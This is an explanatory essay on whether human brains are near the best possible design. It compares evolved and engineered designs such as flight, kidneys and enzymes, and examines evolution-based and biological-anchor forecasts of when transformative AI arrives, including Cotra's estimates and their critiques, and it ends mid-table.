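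Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution someone had shown them, the children succeeded about twice as often as either ape.

Animals have traditions too. Cockatoos in Sydney learned from each other how to open household bins, and the habit spread to 44 suburbs. But no cockatoo tradition has developed into anything like a technology.

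Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to talk or do algebra. A brain has to be good enough to take in what others know. Henrich thinks that culture drove brain growth, because a larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn. In his view, difficult births eventually stopped that growth.

Test scores also show how much the same kind of brain can gain from better surroundings. Average raw scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past century, in some cases by the equivalent of 30 IQ points, far too quickly for genes to be the cause. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, notes that American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling.

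If Henrich is even partly right, science and cities are the work of thousands of generations, so they don't prove that individual brains are excellent. Culture could start to accumulate as soon as brains were just good enough to sustain it, and such brains may be well short of the best possible.

### Differences between people

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 in about 29,000 British adults, and Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in a 2022 review of earlier studies. James Lee and colleagues (2019) found 0.18 when they compared siblings, so shared family background doesn't explain all of the correlation. A correlation of 0.28 means that size accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, so most of the difference in ability between people must come from something else.

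Much of that difference is genetic. Hsu collects studies in which the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlated at 0.77, while those of adopted siblings raised together correlated at only 0.05. These studies mostly cover people from reasonably good environments. Genes account for less of the variation where some children are poor or malnourished.

Studies that measure DNA directly give lower figures. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) examined about 270,000 people, linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence, and estimated that common variants account for about a fifth of the differences in test scores. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants. Lee and colleagues (2018) built polygenic scores from a study of education in 1.1 million people, and these predicted 7 to 10% of the variation in test performance. Laurence Howe and colleagues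 (2022) found that the effects of variants were smaller when they compared siblings, which indicates that some of that predictive power reflects family circumstances.

So the inherited differences are not small. They might still have drawbacks, but the health data don't show an obvious one. Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to higher intelligence test scores tend to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease and attention disorders, but a higher risk of autism.

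People may differ even if the human design is near-optimal, because everyone carries errors. New mutations arise in every child, and selection takes a long time to remove the slightly harmful ones. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) found that rare variants that damage certain genes lower scores on cognitive tests. A perfect copy of the human design could therefore be at a local optimum even though no living person has one. Hsu tries to estimate how much better that copy would be.

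Ancient DNA also suggests that selection hadn't reached an endpoint. Ali Akbari and colleagues (2024) analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. Variants now associated with higher test scores, more schooling and higher incomes became more common. The researchers caution that these measures come from modern industrial societies, so it isn't clear which traits selection favoured at the time. Selection can also reverse direction. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that variants linked to more education became slightly rarer between 1910 and 1990 because carriers had fewer children. If the level of ability associated with having the most descendants changes this easily, it can't be a fixed limit on what brains can do.

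### Could existing genes combine into far higher ability?

Hsu, a physicist, argues that people already carry the variants for intelligence far beyond anything in history, but that no one person has more than a fraction of them. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each has a good and a bad version that are equally common, and their effects add up. An average person has 5,000 good versions. As with coin tosses, the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. Someone with all 10,000 good versions would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. John von Neumann, the mathematician Hsu uses as a benchmark, might have been six standard deviations above average.

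The figure of 100 is too high even on Hsu's other assumptions. Hsu thinks the bad versions are fairly rare, with a frequency of perhaps 10%. An average person would then have 1,000 of them across the estimated 10,000 variants, with a standard deviation of 30, so removing them all would gain 33 standard deviations. If genes cause only half of the variation in scores, the gain falls to about 24. The estimate of 10,000 is also rough, because the statistical noise in the data was larger than the signal.

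Even so, 24 is a very large number, and breeders have achieved changes on that scale. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize strains bred for high and low oil content differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens.

Breeding has also had side effects in farm hens, which often break bones, partly because they draw calcium from their skeletons to make so many shells. Breeders can limit such problems by discarding the animals that do worst in each generation, but someone who assembled a genome with thousands of changes at once would have no such check. If the bad versions of genes are simply errors, removing them should do little harm and may improve health, but removing them all could be disastrous if some persist because they help with something else.

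It is also doubtful that the effects would keep adding up. Hsu argues that they add up among ordinary people because rare variants seldom occur together, so any interactions between them hardly show. That is a good reason to trust the sums for people who exist. But in the model with 1,000 bad versions, even someone six standard deviations above average has 820. The data don't cover a person with none, and the gains could shrink long before that.

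IQ scores also stop meaning much at the far extremes. The tests rank people against each other, and only about one person in a billion scores six standard deviations above average. Beyond that there is almost nobody to compare with, so "30 standard deviations" doesn't describe any particular ability.

The Algernon argument does little to rebut Hsu, because it concerns simple changes and Hsu proposes thousands. But the case that ordinary human brains reason well below the best possible level doesn't depend on Hsu's extrapolation. Hsu cites a 1952 study in which the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists and found median scores about four standard deviations above average. Given a correlation of 0.28 between brain size and test scores, people who score that high should have brains only about a tenth larger than average.

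## How evolved designs compare with engineered ones

Evolution and engineers have both produced things that fly, capture sunlight, filter blood and lift weights. Comparing them can show how hard it is for engineers to outperform evolution at tasks other than thinking. The research group AI Impacts set out to collect such pairs in *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), hoping to learn what to expect when engineers build minds.

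### Flight

In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts multiplied each flyer's mass by the distance it covered and divided by the energy it used. A score of 1 means one joule moves one kilogram one metre.

*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) calculated the score for the wandering albatross, the bird with the largest wingspan. It averages 12 metres a second on about 50 watts, or 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying that by its mass of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms gives a score of 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule. The best of nine machines, the Boeing 747-400, scored 0.39 to 0.83. The blog post *flights of wonder* concluded that "evolution mostly won."

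In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar plane that weighs 75 kilograms, and the result reversed. The Zephyr's score was 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's.

That score is wrong because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a whole flight, 56,000 kilometres, by the energy in a single charge of the batteries. The plane recharges them from the sun so that it can fly at night, as Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains. The flight also lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, according to the US Army's account, not the 26 days that AI Impacts gives, which was the previous record. With one charge a night for 62 nights, the score falls to 1.8, inside the albatross's range. Counting the sunlight that powers the plane by day would lower it further.

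The albatross also has a hidden source of energy, because it soars on the wind and Fernandez counted only the energy from its food. A pigeon, which mostly flaps, is a fairer comparison for a jet. According to the transport blog Greater Auckland, a pigeon uses about 7.5 kilojoules to move each kilogram one kilometre, a score of 0.13. The 747 does three to six times better, but most of the weight it moves is the aeroplane itself and its fuel. At the pigeon's rate, moving a passenger with luggage one kilometre would take 0.7 megajoules, while a jet uses about 1.5 megajoules per seat. So the jet is more efficient only if its own weight counts as useful load.

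Ignoring mass greatly favours small animals. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) estimates that a monarch butterfly flies at least 100 kilometres on a kilojoule, though it calls the estimate very rough. A 747 flies two millimetres on the same energy. But the butterfly weighs only about half a gram, and it scores lower than the 747 once mass is included.

Evolved flyers also differ in efficiency. Live Science's *Birds Best Bats In Flying Game* describes wind-tunnel tests in which birds could fly 28% farther than bats of similar size on the same energy and at the same speed. The bats may get something else in return, but they aren't near-optimal in distance per joule, even compared with other animals.

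### Sunlight, kidneys, muscles and enzymes

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a wider set of comparisons in a 2020 forecast of AI. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* traces them to research by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. The comparisons are rough estimates. The table corrects two of them and adds some well-known figures for speed, muscles and enzymes.

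| Job | Measure | Evolved | Engineered | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | Kilograms × metres per joule | Albatross, 1.4 to 3.0 | Boeing 747, 0.39 to 0.83 | Evolved, 2 to 8 times |
| Flight | Top speed in level flight | Swift, 31 m/s | SR-71 jet, 980 m/s | Engineered, 30 times |
| Capturing sunlight | Share of the energy captured | Crops, about 1% | Solar panels, about 20% | Engineered, 20 times |
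| Capturing sunlight | Time to repay the energy of construction | Fast-growing water plants, half a day | Solar panels, about a year | Evolved, 700 times |
| Cleaning blood | Average power | Kidneys, 6 to 8 W | Dialysis machine, 170 W | Evolved, 20 to 30 times |
| Movement | Power per kilogram | Bird flight muscle, 100 to 200 W | Electric aircraft motor, 5,000 W | Engineered, 25 to 50 times |
| Movement | Load lifted per kilogram of arm | Human arm, 5 kg | Industrial robot arm, 0.25 kg | Evolved, 20 times |
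| Speeding up reactions | Rate when the starting chemical is scarce, per molar per second | Typical enzyme, 10^5 | None (physical limit, 10^8 to 10^9) | Enzyme 1,000 to 10,000 times below the limit |

The first correction concerns kidneys. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages out at 170 watts. The original comparison guessed from the kidneys' weight that they use half a watt, and so put the machine more than 300 times behind. But kidneys are unusually hungry organs. They use 7 to 10% of the body's energy at rest, and that shrinks the gap to 20 or 30 times. (Dialysis also does only part of a healthy kidney's work, so the two are not quite doing the same job.)

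The original comparison estimated a solar panel's payback time from its price. It converted $1 per watt of capacity into energy at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which gave about 4,000 days, or 8,000 times as long as a water plant takes to double its mass. But a panel's price includes wages and profits, which have no equivalent in a plant's growth. If we count only the energy used to make the panel, the payback time is about a year, or roughly 700 times the plant's doubling time.

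Whether muscles or motors are better depends on the measure. Motors are more powerful, and they are also more efficient, converting more than 90% of their electricity into motion, while muscles convert only 20 to 25% of the energy in food into work. But birds carry better fuel. A kilogram of fat holds about 37 megajoules, which gives a muscle at least 7 megajoules of work. Even the very good batteries in the Zephyr solar drone hold only 1.6 megajoules per kilogram.

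Enzymes, the proteins that speed up a cell's chemical reactions, can be compared with a physical limit. An enzyme can't work faster than molecules drift into it, which limits it to 10^8 to 10^9 on the measure in the table. A few famous enzymes come close, but *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Bar-Even et al., 2011) collected data on several thousand and found that the typical one is at about 10^5.

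This suggests that long selection doesn't reliably produce near-perfect parts. Many enzymes are far older than neurons, and selection has acted on them in enormous populations of microbes. It apparently improved most of them only until they were good enough, because a faster enzyme doesn't help a cell if another reaction limits the overall rate.

### Is there a pattern?

Engineered designs tend to beat organisms on raw output, such as speed and power, because engineers can use metals, temperatures and quantities of fuel that no animal could survive. It is less clear that organisms win on efficiency. In the table, they lead on blood cleaning and in one version of the flight comparison, but they are less efficient than solar panels and electric motors.

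Organisms have their largest and most consistent lead over engineered designs in building and repairing themselves. A leaf grows from air, water and a little soil, and a bird replaces broken feathers by growing new ones. According to the comparisons for Cotra's report, the fat and protein in a brain contain about 2,000 kilocalories, roughly what a person eats in a day. Making a graphics processor takes far more energy.

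This lead matters less for brains than for leaves, because a newly grown brain can't do much until it has been trained. At 20 watts, a brain uses more than 3,000 kilowatt-hours by the age of 18, over a thousand times the energy in its tissue. Every new brain has to repeat that training, while developers can copy a trained model.

### Birds, brains and planes

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that intelligence is hard to engineer, or that engineers would need an equally intricate and economical design to produce it.

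Suppose human-level AI required only a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Kokotajlo asked whether the human brain would look any different in that world, and gave five reasons why it wouldn't.

A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so selection would favour any trick that got the same ability from a smaller one. It would also favour built-in instincts over longer training, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably be eaten before it grew up. Evolution could easily produce such refinements, since selection was already acting on millions of animals over millions of generations. A simple brain with no instincts might be very capable and still leave few descendants, because it would have no drive to reproduce. Evolved things usually puzzle people even when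 a simple design would do the job. For example, few people before the Wright brothers understood how buzzards could soar without flapping.

The reasoning is sound. An observation helps decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. We should expect an intricate, efficient brain whether AI is hard or easy, so finding one is not evidence for either view.

Kokotajlo says that anyone who points to a special property of the brain must also show that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to get it soon after they have enough computing power. Extra power can make design easier because cruder designs start to work. Planes never needed to flap or take off from a branch as birds do.

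Data efficiency is Kokotajlo's main example of a property that might pass both tests. The argument was that an AI that ran companies or designed chips would have few examples to learn from, and the world would change before a slow learner caught up. Researchers had also been trying to build efficient learners for decades, and larger networks were improving too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it, because someone in 1895 could have made a similar one about the energy use and steering of flying machines.

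The evidence since then mostly supports Kokotajlo. Language models still train on about 100,000 times as many words as a teenager has encountered, yet they can win mathematics competitions, as a 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten pointed out. So high ability in at least some difficult subjects didn't require human data efficiency. But mathematics has much more written material, and many more answers that a computer can check, than running a company does.

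### When engines caught up with muscles

Kokotajlo also argued that one or two key quantities can predict roughly when engineers will match nature. For flight, Kokotajlo guessed that the key quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. A research assistant then collected these ratios for engines from the age of steam onwards. The ratios rose steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched that of bird muscle.

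The equivalent for AI would be enough computing power to train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. On this view, once engineers have that much computing power, they should need only a few more years to work out the details.

There is no record of the power or weight of many early engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of the whole locomotive, and the line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that better figures would change the result much. That seems right, because engines improved so much over the period that a twofold error would shift the crossing point only a little.

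The history of 1903 is a better test of what the graph can show. The Wright brothers' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 82 kilograms, or 110 watts per kilogram. Their rival Samuel Langley's engine had roughly four times as much power for its weight, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo wrote that insight and experiment decided who invented flight but not in which decade. Langley's failure fits that claim well, and it also shows that a good engine is no use on an aircraft that can't fly properly.

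People could also fly without matching the power of bird muscle. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, yet a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel in 1979. The aircraft's light materials and very large wing made up for the missing power. If engines had stopped improving in 1890, flight would probably still have come, though perhaps much later.

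Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like to see other cases. Fusion is a discouraging example. By the 1990s experimental reactors had reached many times the temperature of the sun's centre, but thirty years later there was still no fusion power station. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one living species has built a technological civilisation. With so few cases, and a key quantity that is easiest to identify in hindsight, the graph isn't enough to predict when AI will arrive.

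### Cotra's 2.5 orders of magnitude

Cotra used comparisons like these more directly. Her forecast required an estimate of how much computing an AI would use to match a brain, which depends on how well machine-learning algorithms use their computing compared with brains. Nobody could measure that, so she looked at how far engineers were behind evolution elsewhere. She guessed that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, which means between 30 and 3,000 times worse.

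Cotra used the guess in more than one place in her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, such as a program that played the video game StarCraft with a honeybee. For running a human-level AI, she settled on a tenfold penalty, which raised the requirement from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The penalty for training was larger: a brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up, and her median for an AI that learned in the same way was 10^27 operations.

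In 2026 a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised an objection quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He argued that most of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and "would have given a very similar estimate" 20 years earlier or later. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, hadn't come across the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

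Cotra's own forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over 20 years. At that rate, if machine learning was 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain in 2020, it should have been around five behind in 2000 and should be close to level by 2040. A method that gives a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude in all three years must be wrong in at least two of them, even allowing for an error of one order of magnitude either way.

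The objection doesn't apply to every comparison on Cotra's list. One involved the V100, a graphics processor Nvidia released in 2017, and would have given a very different answer in 2000. The V100 does about 50 trillion operations a second on 300 watts. An ordinary processor in 2000 did about 500 million on 20 watts, so the V100 does some 6,700 times as many per joule. But this comparison is of chips, and Cotra needed to know about algorithms.

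Engineers have improved their designs at very different rates in different fields. While chips were improving thousands of times over, airliners didn't even halve the fuel they used per seat. This counts against one possible defence of the method, which is that evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs, and that how far each has got depends mainly on how much searching it has done. If that were true, the gap between them would be similar in every field at any given time, and we could learn something about AI from kidneys, but engineers should also be catching up at a similar rate everywhere.

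The gaps weren't similar in 2020 either. In the original estimates, both extremes came from solar panels, which were ten times better than evolution's designs in the share of sunlight they capture and 10,000 times worse in the time they take to repay their cost. Different measures could have produced almost any average, so the figure of 2.5 deserves very little weight as an estimate of how machine learning compared with the brain.

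## Evolution and the brain as yardsticks for when machine intelligence arrives

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding anything. Some writers conclude that engineers, who can plan and understand, should produce it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued this since 1976 by comparing AI with flight. People could see from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible long before anyone built an aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too.

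People who think the brain is near-optimal believe engineers will struggle to match evolution's designs, while Moravec and Chalmers consider evolution a poor designer that engineers should overtake. Both views could be partly right, because selection may be good at tuning parts but very slow to find new designs.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution found intelligence by blind search, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it in their own way. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers can copy evolution on a computer, varying programs, testing them and keeping the best until they produce intelligence.

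The first version needs a separate reason to believe that AI researchers are good at solving hard problems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone confident enough of that wouldn't need evolution as evidence. The second version needs only enough computing power, which people can try to estimate.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the number of animal neurons by starting with the 10^19 insects alive today. They assume each insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, which makes 10^24 neurons, and multiply by ten to cover other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

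Rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year means simulating those 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time. The computer therefore needs 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The FLOP/s per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to rerun evolution in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
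| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper bound matches their inputs, but the lower bound should be 10^34. They may have counted the saving from grouped neurons twice, which would give 10^31. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, 10^31 was 100 years away and 10^34 was 120.

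A directed search should need much less. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to save computing in several ways:

- They can skip whatever isn't intelligence, such as immune systems and the chemistry of cells.
- They can reward intelligence directly. Natural selection often worked against it, because a better brain cost too much or because animals died too young to benefit from learning.
- They can set tests that get harder in small steps, and step in when the search is stuck at a local optimum.
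- They can stop trying changes that have always been fatal, and use the results of one change to predict the effects of similar ones.
- They can test a program on abstract problems, without simulating a whole life in a realistic world.

Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 would bring 10^34 FLOP/s down to 10^9, less than a phone can do, while saving five would leave the task far beyond any computer. So the estimate rules out copying evolution in full, but it doesn't show whether a cleverer version would be feasible.

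### What our own existence can't tell us

Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. But intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. This is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One person learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for a world with many people. That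 makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she sees her room number, and the two effects cancel.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. But it has strange consequences. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to the existence of infinitely many people like us must become certain of it. Without the assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so the evidence has to come from the details of Earth's history.

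Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers need intelligence to evolve in their own lineage but not in any other, so the selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses are intelligent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since evolved good memories and tool use. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's abilities therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

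This leaves out what happened before and after. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve. Only one lineage went from crow-like abilities to human ones, although that may be because the first species with technology leaves little room for a second. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

Timing is also informative. Suppose that intelligence required n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole time a planet is habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about 4.4 billion years, and Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among the rare planets where every step happens in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is

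(4.4 / 5.5)^n

For 7 steps this is 21%, for 20 steps about 1%, and for 100 steps about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps. Hard steps also tend to be evenly spaced on the planets where they all happen, so it is unlikely that more than one fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this model, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves early in Earth's habitable period. We arrived fairly late, so perhaps intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

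Even if Carter is right, AI could still be achievable, because engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. The hard steps would be an obstacle for them only if those steps were in the design of brains. The evidence from other animals and from timing makes that less likely, without ruling it out. This evidence supports the view that engineers can find a design for intelligence, but it doesn't help to predict when they will.

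### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which Cotra took to mean making the economy grow about ten times as fast. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, her model treats computing as the main bottleneck. It estimates how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, reduces that number every year as algorithms improve, and finds the year when a developer could afford that many operations.

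The first estimate comes from six biological anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 weights. The number of operations needed to train it is roughly

F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the network's FLOP/s and P is its number of weights. H is the effective horizon, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The rest of the formula gives the number of trials it needs, which is about 6 × 10^14 for a network of this size. If each trial lasts a year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^38 operations. Cotra's median for long horizons, which combines a range of values for each quantity, is 10^38.

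A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so its horizon is very short. Cotra thought that TAI might need a much longer one, because it would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave people that ability by selecting among whole lives. She also saw ways to shorten the horizon, such as rewarding sensible steps without waiting for the final result, or training on short tasks to build skills that may carry over to long ones.

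| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's operations up to age 32, multiplied to allow for worse algorithms | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large network, feedback after minutes, hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
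| Long horizon | Large network, feedback after weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the activity of animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could nearly afford that much computing in 2020. She thought that if it were enough, one of them would probably have built TAI already, or at least earned far more money from AI.

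### Was the evolution anchor too high or too low?

Cotra estimated that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 synapses, and gave it 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of these animals alive at any time, the total is

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

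Later writers sometimes quote a different figure, such as the 10^45 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). The article agrees with Cotra that animals other than nematodes make little difference, but Shulman and Bostrom's figures for insects suggest otherwise. A fruit fly has about 10^8 synapses. At about one operation per synapse per second, the rate Cotra used for worms, 10^19 flies would do 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as all the nematodes. Most insects have much smaller brains than fruit flies, so the true figure is probably lower, but insects could easily matter more than worms.

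Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a similar total with its least detailed model of neurons, which requires a computer running at 10^34 FLOP/s for a year, or 3 × 10^41 operations. With electrically realistic neurons, the total is a million times higher.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, also objected that a computer would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. His examples were the computer game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a model of the atmosphere that ran on a 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s machine. Running either for 10^16 seconds would take at most 4 × 10^29 operations, a negligible addition to 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), worked out the effect of Sempere's criticism and others.

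But that is the compute needed for one small world. If each of the 10^21 worms needed surroundings as detailed as a *Minecraft* player's, the total would be 5 × 10^48 operations. The environment would take more compute than the brains if it needed over 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Nobody knows how detailed it would have to be, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to find out after about 15 hours. Simulating every atom would take 10^60 operations, but most of those would go to processes that have little to do with intelligence, such as liver chemistry.

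The forecaster Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from sunlight, which avoided the need to count animals. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year. Erdil converted this into operations using the Landauer limit, allowed for inefficiency and for energy unrelated to evolution, and got 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the brain's efficiency instead and got 6 × 10^40.

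The energy in sunlight provides a rough check on that second figure. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 operations, so Ahuja and Schmidt's result implies that brains use one joule of sunlight in every three million. That share is believable because plants capture only about 0.1% of sunlight, animals eat only some of the plants, and brains use only a small share of the food. Cotra's 10^41 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the computation in animal brains, probably within a factor of about a hundred.

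Erdil estimated that correcting for the selection effect could raise the requirement further, by up to six orders of magnitude, but would not raise it if the abilities that matter for AI evolved within the past ten million years.

Engineers already train useful systems with far less computation, which is the best reason to think the anchor is too high. AlphaStar, a program that learned to play *StarCraft*, took about 10^23 operations to train. At 10^25 operations a second, evolution did that much in a hundredth of a second. If evolution were a good guide to how much computation training takes, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Cotra knew this and mentioned other ways to use less computation, such as smaller populations, since the number of worms depended on how much food there was, not how many the search needed. She left the anchor at 10^41 partly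 to make up for computation she hadn't counted. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, would have reduced the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

### Can a brain date a machine?

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. The essay compared this to predicting AI's arrival from when computers would be able to draw 20 watts, the power a brain uses. The amount of computation a task takes depends on the method, and better methods keep appearing. No amount of extra computation would have turned ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find better methods than those of 2020, and so to build AI well before the 2050s.

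In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2002, but human-level AI didn't follow because nobody yet knew how to write or train the software.

Defenders of the anchors replied that the method was meant to show less than Yudkowsky supposed. Cotra said only that researchers could probably train TAI with 2020's methods and an amount of computing between the lifetime and evolution anchors, given a few years of trying. She didn't say they would do it that way. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, that the method is meant to set limits on when AI might come.

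This is a fair reply to the 20-watt example, because more computing does improve neural networks, while more watts alone wouldn't. ELIZA is a poor comparison for the same reason. But the upper limit is only as reliable as the evolution anchor, which leaves out the environment and might be too low by many orders of magnitude. The range from 10^28 to 10^41 is also so wide that the forecast depends heavily on how someone spreads probability across it.

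Carl Shulman replied differently, arguing that better hardware drives better software. If researchers find good algorithms soon after they have enough computing power to test them, computing power sets the pace even when the methods change completely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports some evidence for this. In small training runs of 10^18 operations, algorithms have doubled in efficiency only about every 13 months, compared with eight months in the usual estimate. Nearly all of that slower progress came from one change, the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many other improvements help only in large runs, so researchers would have been unlikely to notice them without large computers.

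### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's median date for transformative AI (TAI) was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. TAI in her sense hasn't arrived, since world economic growth hasn't sped up tenfold, so nobody can say yet whether her date is right. But there are now six years of data on the quantities she used to calculate it.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox that draws on Epoch AI's data. The comparison is of effective compute, which is the number of operations in the largest training runs multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected it to grow 3.6 times a year. It grew 10.7 times a year. (That doesn't mean that AI became 10.7 times as capable, because ability rises much more slowly than computing.)

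| | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
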